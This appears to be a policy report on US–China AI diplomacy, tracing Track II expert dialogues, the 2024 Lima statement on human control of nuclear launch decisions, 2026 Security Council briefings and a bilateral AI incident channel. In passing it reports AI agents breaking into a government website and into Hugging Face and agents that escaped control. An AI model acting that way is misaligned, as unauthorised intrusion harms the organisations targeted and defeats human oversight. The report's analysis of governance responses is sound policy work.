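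Governments have reason to care whether they hear from an executive or a scientist. An executive knows the product but has a business to protect. For example, common tests suit Anthropic, which already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and Delangue's praise of open-source models suits his company, which hosts them. A scientist has less to gain but cannot promise that any government or company will cooperate.

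A Track II dialogue could bring the Council a proposal that people from rival countries have already agreed on, which individual briefers cannot do. In September 2026 members heard four people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is and what to do. The three executives among them all ran companies based in the United States. In 2023 one of the two outside experts was Chinese, but none of the outside briefers at the three later meetings worked in China. If an American and a Chinese scientist had presented a joint proposal, the two governments would have found it harder to dismiss as the other side's idea.

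### What members would put in writing

By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments, written by Switzerland. In it, the members recognised that new technology brings promise and risks for peace, and pledged to take scientific advances into account more systematically. The statement is about science in general and sets no rules for AI.

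The passages that members deleted matter more for outside experts than the ones they kept. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts apparently referred to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists who could supply the Council with evidence, and encouraged the secretary-general to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular countries. The passage on scientists would have let them argue that the Council had asked to hear from them regularly, instead of waiting for a Council president who happened to be interested, though it would not have given anyone a seat.

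The members also dropped a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science. The word appeared again in a joint statement on AI that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025, at the end of its two-year term, with support from France, Denmark and Greece. The four urged governments and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that they avoided taking a position on how to govern AI. Even so, they issued the statement in their own names, so it does not commit the other eleven members.

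Cyber security has a similar history. After a debate in June 2021, Estonia drafted a presidential statement and consulted the other members one by one. Most members supported the statement's aims, but Estonia gave up because they could not agree on how to describe international law in cyberspace and some worried about interfering with talks in the General Assembly. If a Council member could not get a cautious text adopted on a subject the UN had discussed for two decades, an outside group is unlikely to do better on AI.

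### The path of one proposal

Incident reporting is a good proposal to trace because it is specific and the Ditchley scientists had asked governments to track AI incidents. If their dialogue had fed into the Council, the idea might have come up at one of the next meetings.

There is little sign that states proposed a system for reporting AI accidents before 2026. Security Council Report's review of states' AI proposals up to the end of 2025 mentions Slovenia's call for regular briefings and Somalia's for monitoring threats, but no reporting system. The review gives only selected examples, so a delegate may have suggested one. Delangue and Amodei both raised the idea in September 2026. Delangue had the best credentials to do so, since by his account Hugging Face was the first company to disclose a cyberattack by an autonomous AI agent.

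The need was easy to see because, while the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. Press accounts do not show any Council member taking up the two executives' proposal, though China's call for emergency response comes fairly close. The members did not adopt the proposal in any text at the meeting.

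Neither executive needed Ditchley to come up with the idea, because governments already had a model in the General Assembly's work on cyber security. That work led in 2024 to a directory of officials whom states can contact about serious incidents, and by January 2026, 121 states had named a contact. Russia, which generally wants cyber issues kept out of the Council, recommended the directory to Lebanon at a Council meeting in September 2024, after pagers and other devices had exploded across the country. The directory helps governments reach each other, but it does not oblige an AI company to tell anyone that its agents have escaped, the gap Delangue and Amodei wanted to close.

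The United States and China had also discussed a notification system for serious AI incidents before the executives proposed one on Wednesday, The Times of Israel reported that day. The two governments announced a channel on Friday, after a summit between their presidents. Because they had the idea first, the agreement does not show that the briefers brought it about. The attack on Hugging Face probably explains why so many people were asking for the same thing at once.

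Council members heard the briefers' proposal, but there is no sign that it changed their agenda, wording or decisions. It is doubtful that the Ditchley scientists had even this much access, because nobody at the Council is reported to have mentioned them.

The broader record on AI is a little better. Company warnings and Bengio's years of public argument may have encouraged France to hold a meeting on loss of control. But France had many other reasons, including its own summit, its part in the 2025 joint statement and a summer of alarming incidents.

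### Whether the Council is the wrong place

Russia argues that governments should discuss AI in forums where every country has a seat. It may have other motives, since it has a veto to protect and objects to much of the Council's work on technology, but other countries share the concern. Egypt said in a 2024 Council debate on cyber threats that the Council should not legislate for the rest of the UN. African members, which have been especially vocal about the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, would have no veto over rules the Council made.

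The Council works best when it can identify who did what, as with an invasion or a breach of sanctions. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, argues that AI often makes this harder because private companies are involved and outsiders cannot see how their systems work. It adds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise. Members have continued to hear from experts, but in separate sessions, including an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

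The UN Charter is only a minor obstacle to Council action on AI. The Council decides what counts as a threat to peace, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could do the same for an AI system that had escaped human control. But it lacks agreement among its permanent members, two of which lead the world in AI and one of which doubts that the Council should discuss the subject.

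Supporters answer that a debate can matter without a resolution. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that when states keep repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control", the opposite position becomes harder to defend, and the idea may eventually become customary international law. Such law depends on how states behave and on their belief that the law requires that behavior. The argument is more convincing for weapons, where many states already accept the principle, than for the safety of commercial AI systems, where the United States openly rejects international control.

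The Security Council first debated small arms in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them fourteen years later. In the meantime, it addressed them through arms embargoes and peacekeeping mandates, while General Assembly processes developed the general rules. A similar division of labour might suit AI, but at the same pace the Council, which first debated AI in 2023, would not adopt a general resolution on it until 2037.

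The attention a Council meeting brings is still useful to an outside group, because few other meetings put a proposal in front of the American and Chinese governments together, on the record and with the press watching. But a speech to the Council is a poor way to get a text changed, because delegates arrive with prepared statements and have no document to negotiate. An outsider who wants more than publicity would do better to speak to the presiding government before it writes the concept note, or to a member willing to draft something.

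Security Council Report recommends an informal expert group on technology, which would meet regularly and could hear from companies and civil society. A few interested members could start one without a vote. Britain did this in 2009 with a group on protecting civilians, which meets before members negotiate the renewal of peacekeeping mandates. A technology group would probably be more useful to a Track II dialogue than another invitation to brief, because it would reach the diplomats who draft texts while they can still use the advice.

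A binding rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons with AI may be the most likely of these proposals to become a resolution. It is narrow, it resembles a step the Council has already taken, and Kratsios's objection to a global regulatory scheme does not obviously apply to it. If the Council ever adopts such a rule, Amodei could fairly claim some of the credit, though Morocco suggested much the same approach a year before he spoke.

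## Unofficial US–China talks on military AI and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had discussed military AI with Chinese experts in unofficial talks, told KPBS that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". His claim is easier to test than the one about the Geneva company talks because the agreement is a single sentence, an American official has described negotiating it, and one of the unofficial dialogues had reported a similar sentence seven months earlier.

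### One sentence from Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

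The 2024 statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so either government could abandon it without breaking international law. It does not provide for inspections or define "human control". Reporters asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would honour the agreement. He replied, "No, obviously not," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

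The sentence is also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could still have AI detect incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might simply approve the recommendation. Some descriptions suggest a broader promise, such as Patricia Kim's in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, which describes a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems.

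Sullivan presented the agreement as a first step for two countries that had agreed on almost nothing about AI or nuclear risk. He did not claim that it had averted an imminent danger. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly says that the statement reduced concern about automated launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, showed that major powers could agree on the subject.

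### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held their first round of talks on AI and national security in October 2019. At a public event transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two governments hardly discussed it with each other. He and his colleagues hoped that any norms the two countries developed would later spread to others, as some nuclear norms had.

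Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister for foreign affairs, led the Chinese team, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the American team, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, later took over from Allen. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, paid for the meetings. The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and had completed 11 rounds by January 2025.

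Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not know how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to deploy them quickly and without safeguards, and may take the same risks to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. Memos in which both teams described the same failures weakened this reason to rush.

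The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country was China and which was the United States. The first set already included AI and the use of nuclear weapons. Later, at in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in war games about an AI error that escalates a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyber security scholar, recalled that almost everyone in these discussions stressed keeping a human in the loop.

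The participants also compiled a glossary, because they kept finding that they used the same words differently. They were encouraged by the five permanent members of the Security Council, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work. Each AI team wrote its own definitions instead of trying to agree on shared ones, and readers can compare them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared on 30 August 2024, with additions in 2025 and 2026. For the 2025 additions, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and both defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

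Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, said the discussions revealed different assumptions about technology and security behind terms such as "meaningful human control". The presidents later used "human control" without defining it.

The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole believes helped them build trust. Members of both teams have since written papers on military AI, which Brookings collected in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said the dialogue had met its original aim of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. But she admitted that tension between the governments had limited its progress, and that new sanctions made the meetings harder.

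### The dialogue in Thailand

A separate group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same time as the first official US–China meeting on AI. Most public information about it comes from DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which interviewed Shanahan and a former senior US official who asked not to be named. The article does not identify the group's convener or any Chinese participant. The group began discussing AI in about 2018, and Shanahan joined around 2020, after retiring as the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

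According to the former official, the Chinese participants preferred to start from broad principles, while the Americans wanted to discuss practice. In one exercise, an AI-controlled weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot, although nobody ordered the attack. The participants realised that neither government would believe the other's claim that an algorithm had made a mistake. A country could hope to prove such a claim only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

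The group therefore worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and then standards for testing military AI. The draft standards covered what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine one of its weapons, so each would need some way to show that it had found and fixed the cause before using the weapon again. The Americans hoped to finalise the standards in Thailand.

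They met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. This is better evidence of access to officials than most Track II dialogues on AI have, though it covers only the American side. The former official could only hope that the Chinese participants were briefing their government too.

A participant also told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the presidents' summit in November 2023 without Track II dialogues, because officials needed to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but China had attended the Bletchley summit two weeks earlier, and by then few governments needed an unofficial group to convince them that AI was important.

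### Who used the words first

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published on 5 April 2024, reports that the American and Chinese teams had reached a "common understanding" that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue could therefore have influenced the presidents' later statement, but American officials had started making similar proposals earlier.

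*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) set out the joint position of France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the United Nations, a US official later quoted the three countries' commitment on human control, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. In June 2023 Sullivan said the White House would seek a global accord on the subject, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to The Japan Times (2024). Fox News carried a fuller version of his remarks.

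| Date | Who | What humans would control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the UK and the US | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| June 2023 | Sullivan | Any authorisation to use nuclear weapons |
| April 2024 | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| May 2024 | Dean | The decision on "nuclear employment" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

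The presidents' sentence is closer to the experts' version than to the 2022 commitment, which also covered the steps that inform a decision. China may have found the narrower promise easier to accept because it leaves a government free to use AI in its warning systems. But Sullivan had proposed something similarly narrow ten months before the Brookings article, and the 2022 commitment already contained the phrase "maintain human control". A diplomat could therefore have written the Lima sentence from official American texts alone.

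The Brookings article does not give a date for the teams' understanding. If they reached it in 2020 or 2021, they may have been ahead of the governments, and a dated memo from those years would considerably strengthen Shanahan's case. It is also unclear which dialogues he meant. He told DefenseScoop that nuclear command and control was one reason to hold such talks, but the work he described was about autonomous weapons and testing.

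### Why China agreed

The United States gave up nothing in Lima, since it had already made a broader commitment on its own. China had turned down the same idea a year earlier, so its agreement is what needs explaining.

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, newspapers reported that they might announce an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. They did not, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. Other states were also hesitant. The United States included a sentence on human control in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it by November so that other states would sign.

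China's resistance seems to have lasted well into 2024. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference text ruling out AI in nuclear launches. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that China had been reluctant for months to hold any nuclear arms talks.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was running both while China was refusing and when it agreed, so the dialogue alone cannot explain why China agreed in November 2024 rather than a year earlier. Official negotiation fits the timing better, since Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Biden was also about to leave office, so any agreement with him had to come at the November meeting, although Chinese officials have not said that this influenced them.

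Supporters of Track II could answer that persuasion is slow, as it was at Pugwash. Chinese experts accepted the principle by April 2024, before their government did in November, as one would expect if the experts had helped to persuade it.

Another explanation is that the two governments gave up almost nothing by making the promise, since no leader wants to hand over the power to start a nuclear war. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". This helps explain why the governments agreed on nuclear weapons before any other military use of AI, but it doesn't explain why such an easy promise took so long.

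Sullivan says nothing on security is "low-hanging fruit" with China. Chinese officials are suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risk and tend to see a proposed limit on a capability as a "trap", as he put it in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would expose a difference between China and Russia.

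Lawfare suggests that China may also have been influenced by "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival made it. The Americans had already promised what they were offering, which could have made the offer look even less valuable.

If this is right, unofficial talks with Americans could most plausibly have helped by bringing Chinese experts to the same conclusion, which they could then recommend at home as their own view. The Chinese government would then have had some reason to believe the proposal was not a trap. The same argument worked for the Soviet scientists who came to favour limits on missile defence. But no Chinese official has confirmed that anything like this happened.

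David Edelman of the Brookings dialogue adds another possibility in his 2025 essay for Brookings. Around 2020, he writes, serious defence officials in both capitals suspected the other country of putting AI on or near the nuclear button. Experts who explained how their own country thought about the technology could have reduced that fear. (The essay also says that formal engagement was "non-existent" while the dialogue was under way, which is a fair description of much of the period but not of 2024, when officials were negotiating.)

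### What the people involved say

Sullivan, the most senior negotiator to have discussed the statement publicly, does not credit Track II talks with producing it. In his essay, he calls such talks valuable and says they should continue, but writes that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments. When reporters at Lima asked what had changed China's position, he said he could not speak for its decision-making, and added that the agreement reached that day had not been in place at Woodside.

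Sullivan has an obvious interest in emphasising his own diplomacy, just as Shanahan has in emphasising unofficial talks, so Sullivan's silence does not prove that the experts contributed nothing. His colleague Sarah Beran recalled floating ideas about military talks through Track II. The administration could have done the same with nuclear weapons, but she did not say that it had.

Kahl, who had worked on defence policy in the same administration, said at the Brookings event that the dialogue had identified human control of nuclear launches as an area of agreement. He said he was proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle", but did not say that they had taken it from the dialogue.

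Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo and helped pay for the talks, went further and said that the progress had come from "the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the glossary appeared only eleven weeks before Lima, when Sullivan had been negotiating for about a year. Also, the first six terms the teams discussed for it were about weapons, autonomy and people's interaction with machines, not nuclear forces.

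Edelman gives the most balanced explanation of any participant. He writes that people outside government "sustained" the dialogue that led to the statement and that official diplomacy "accelerated" it. According to an article in China-US Focus, unofficial dialogues, including this one, laid an important foundation for talks between the governments. Neither account names an official who changed position because of the experts' proposals.

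There is therefore good evidence that the dialogues had access to American officials. They did not put nuclear weapons and AI on Washington's agenda, because the administration had its own policy by 2022. Similar wording in the dialogues and the 2024 statement is weak evidence of influence, because officials had used that wording first. The dialogues may have made it easier for China to accept the idea behind the statement, but the only people who say they were necessary took part in them.

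### Whether the Chinese participants spoke for themselves

Critics doubt that the Chinese side of these dialogues is unofficial. Founders Pledge says that Chinese participants need the Communist Party's permission to attend, and Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop called one Chinese participant "a Chinese official". That man had proposed a "75% safety level" for weapons. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the harm was "one dead American". The former official thought the man might have been joking.

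It is also hard to tell when a Chinese expert is departing from government policy, because China has published less policy to compare with. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had issued public rules for military AI, while the participants were still waiting for comparable documents from China. An American who hears a Chinese colleague support human control cannot easily tell whether this is a personal opinion, an official position or an idea that officials want to test.

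The Chinese participants disagree with each other on some subjects. At the Brookings event, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists were debating the question fiercely. But this was a fairly safe topic, because an expert in Beijing can doubt a technical forecast without contradicting the government's nuclear policy.

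The American participants are not entirely independent either. Kahl and Allen had held senior military or defence posts, and the group that went to Thailand consulted the Pentagon before leaving. But they are free to criticise their government in public, and many former officials do.

Defenders of the dialogues reply that the Chinese participants are useful because they are close to the government. A professor with no connections might speak more freely, but nobody in the leadership would hear about the conversation. The former US official was not worried even about spies at the meetings: "We actually want to impart information." This is a good answer for Americans who want to explain their views to Beijing. The Soviet case was similar, since the scientists who mattered were those the leadership trusted.

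If the Chinese experts needed permission to take part, though, the claim about Lima is harder to prove, because their understanding with Brookings may have reflected a decision their superiors had already made. In that case, US officials would have learned from the dialogue that an agreement was possible, which is useful to a negotiator, but the dialogue would not have persuaded Beijing of anything. The published documents are consistent with either explanation.

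### Geneva, June 2026

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran the Geneva conference at which Edelman and Xiao presented their dialogue. In the Brookings podcast recorded there, Edelman told his colleague Ryan Hass that "mutual interest", not mutual trust, had kept the dialogue going. Both countries feared that AI could draw them into a war neither wanted and that terrorists could use it for hacking or biological weapons.

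He compared Track II to a UN group of governmental experts on cyber security in which he had once served. Such a group tries to anticipate where policy is heading and works out common understandings, and governments then decide whether to adopt any of them. The comparison describes the limits of Track II well, although governments create those UN groups and ask for their reports, while a think tank has to find its own audience.

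Hass warned against expecting steady progress. In seven years of meetings, some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. If progress is this uneven, funders should not judge such a project by one or two meetings. But organisers can then excuse any unproductive round by saying that the next one will be better, which is hard to disprove.

The conference brought the dialogue to diplomats and experts from many countries, but they were not negotiating a text to which the dialogue could contribute. Some attendees wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Edelman called finding a single organisation to handle the world's concerns about AI a "tall order", because international organisations might be even slower than national governments. He expected US–China talks to remain at the forefront.

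Scott Kennedy, who runs a different Track II dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was less hopeful. He told KPBS that unofficial groups can "buy time" and prepare for official talks but cannot make up for a lack of political leadership from governments. Some participants also said that the Trump administration was paying less attention to them than earlier administrations had.

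In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS suggested extending the principle in the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Britain and France promised more than this in 2022, so they should be easy to persuade. Russia would be harder, since by Sullivan's account it had opposed similar language before.

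## The governments' own US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside the previous November. The second round came in September 2026, and by the end of that week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Unofficial groups kept meeting between the two rounds. Any influence they had should be easier to find in these talks than at the Security Council, because the official talks involved the same two countries and many of the same subjects as the unofficial ones.

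### From Geneva to Beijing

In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and neither government announced an agreement afterwards. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, writes that past US–China efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues. For example, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

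No comparably dramatic event seems to have ended the AI talks. Officials concentrated on nuclear command and control, on which they reached the Lima statement in November 2024, and Biden left office two months later. Little further cooperation followed while China tried to narrow the American lead, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

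Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, although the two countries were still in dispute over the technology. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement the week after the visit, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC there would be a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

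Anthropic had by then withheld its Mythos model from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Hackers with such a model could attack either country, so each government had a reason to talk even without trusting the other. But when Kimmel wrote in September, shortly before the next summit, there were still few details of the promised dialogue.

### An incident channel

The dialogue finally began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026, Bessent spent several hours at JPMorgan's New York headquarters with He Lifeng, China's vice premier and lead trade negotiator, discussing AI, tariffs and critical minerals. Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other about AI, including incidents that affect national security, according to UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said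 they had not discussed American export controls, which avoided an obvious cause of another quarrel like the one in Geneva.

He and Bessent held the first session of the AI dialogue during these talks, which ended on 23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House published the results in a fact sheet. The governments' two promises on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), were to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

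SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House now uses the term for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. China's ministries still call the subject AI.

The promises left most of the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", though having such a line does not oblige either government to use it.

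Trump also made clear that he wanted little more than this. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to a country the United States was beating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports. An incident channel is compatible with this position, because a government can report an accident without handing over the model that caused it or slowing work on the next one. Common safety standards would be much harder to reconcile with his statements.

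The channel could still fail when the governments need it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking it. A call from Washington would help only if somebody in Beijing answered. During the 2023 Chinese spy balloon crisis, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his counterpart on an emergency line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

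The Chinese would also have to believe what they heard. The experts who met in Thailand found in their exercise that neither government would accept the other's claim that an algorithm had made a mistake. The governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what evidence to exchange, which is harder than setting up the line.

### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He described the incident channel as a way for them to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

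The National Committee runs several Track II dialogues and has been involved in exchanges with China since the ping-pong diplomacy of 1972. Bessent's choice of audience does not necessarily show that the committee has influence. The occasion was its 60th anniversary dinner, where China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), and a Treasury secretary about to travel to China had good reasons to attend regardless. Bessent told the committee something about the official talks that evening, but the press reports do not describe him learning anything from its members.

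Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and met Xi the next day. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His call is much broader and vaguer than the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

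The meeting produced modest results on AI. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but they announced no major breakthrough. This description of the pledge comes only from China, because the White House had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump did say at a press conference on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards for super intelligence, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That is friendlier than his remarks in September, though he added that "whoever wins SI wins".

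The leaders' meeting was not a session of the dialogue. The commerce ministry counts the September session as the first, and the White House implied the same by referring to "the next exchange", although some press reports gave the impression that the dialogue would first meet in November. The governments had set the second session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 24 November, then, the dialogue had met once, over at most four days in which the same officials were also negotiating about tariffs.

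### Who thought of the channel first

At least two unofficial groups had worked on AI incidents before the governments did. Their proposals can be set beside the official ones.

| Date | Who | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scientists at Ditchley Park | Governments should track AI incidents |
| May 2024 | The experts who met in Thailand | Standards for what a country should do after an accident with an AI weapon |
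| 20 September 2026 | Bessent | A mechanism for notifying each other, including about national security incidents |
| 23 September 2026 | Amodei and Delangue, at the Security Council | International reporting of serious incidents |
| 25 September 2026 | The White House, on what the two governments had agreed | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

The unofficial groups made their proposals two or three years earlier, but they proposed something different. The Ditchley scientists wanted governments to collect information about incidents, mainly as part of regulating developers, and did not ask the American government to contact the Chinese government. The group in Thailand came closer to the official agreement, because it wanted a country to show its rival that it had found and fixed the cause of an accident. But its draft concerned weapons, and the official agreement includes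 no duty to investigate.

The official wording doesn't help either, because "communication channel" is an ordinary diplomatic phrase and the governments already had emergency lines between their militaries. If anything, the agreement seems weaker than Bessent's proposal, since a notification mechanism suggests that a government should report an incident, while a channel only allows it to. The summer's incidents are enough to explain why Washington wanted a channel.

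The Americans could have tried out the idea in a Track II meeting first. Sarah Beran told KPBS that they had done this before the military talks resumed in 2023. Those ideas came from officials and went back to them. Beran does not say how the Chinese participants responded or whether the Americans changed their proposal in response. The unofficial step may not have been necessary, since both presidents wanted a successful summit.

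The incident channel could have followed the same route. Samm Sacks took part in several "very substantive" Track II discussions on AI in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026, weeks before Bessent made his proposal. But nobody has described an American official using those meetings to test the idea.

### The details that remained open

Unofficial groups had a better chance of influencing the details of the channel than the decision to have one. Between late September and the session planned for 27 November, the governments still had to settle what counted as an incident.

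On 2 October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out what the two governments might discuss in their November talks on AI. It was published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster. The writer had spoken to a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and core participants in US–China Track II talks. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the writer that the governments had been short of time in September and planned to move on to specific problems in November.

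The article first recommends agreeing on how to classify risks, including what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control. Governments would then need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens to a government that fails to report one. It argues that reports build up a record of cases, and that without one nobody can see how the risks are changing. Finally, it suggests bringing AI governance into wider exchanges, with more countries taking part.

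It is unclear whose agenda this was. The article attributes only the general plan for November to the negotiator and presents the suggestions as its own. Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, describes the same list as what the negotiators planned to pursue. If Zaobao is right, Chinese officials had already settled on these subjects. If the list came from the writer's other conversations, Track II participants may have supplied some of it, but the article does not link any suggestion to them.

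The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already begun some of this work, as its members had spent years comparing American and Chinese definitions. Officials trying to agree on the meaning of "loss of control" could save time by reading the group's glossary, even if it did not settle the matter. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion at Brookings in early October about the official talks, so experts were offering advice while it could still be useful.

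Bessent's list in November included incident alerts, but also the testing of models before release, which Yuyuan Tantian had not mentioned. In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already proposed exchanging best practices on testing, so Abiri was asking officials to turn a subject on their agenda into obligations for companies.

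The choice of negotiators may have made it harder for experts to get such advice to the right people. Bessent and He led the dialogue because it was part of the trade talks. Unofficial dialogues on AI had mostly involved foreign policy and military experts, and the group that went to Thailand had consulted the Pentagon. Good contacts at the Pentagon would not necessarily help experts reach the Treasury.

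### Thirteen experts rate twelve topics

In September 2026 Kimmel published a poll of which subjects experts considered worth discussing. He polled two groups: seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from Track II dialogues and AI safety.

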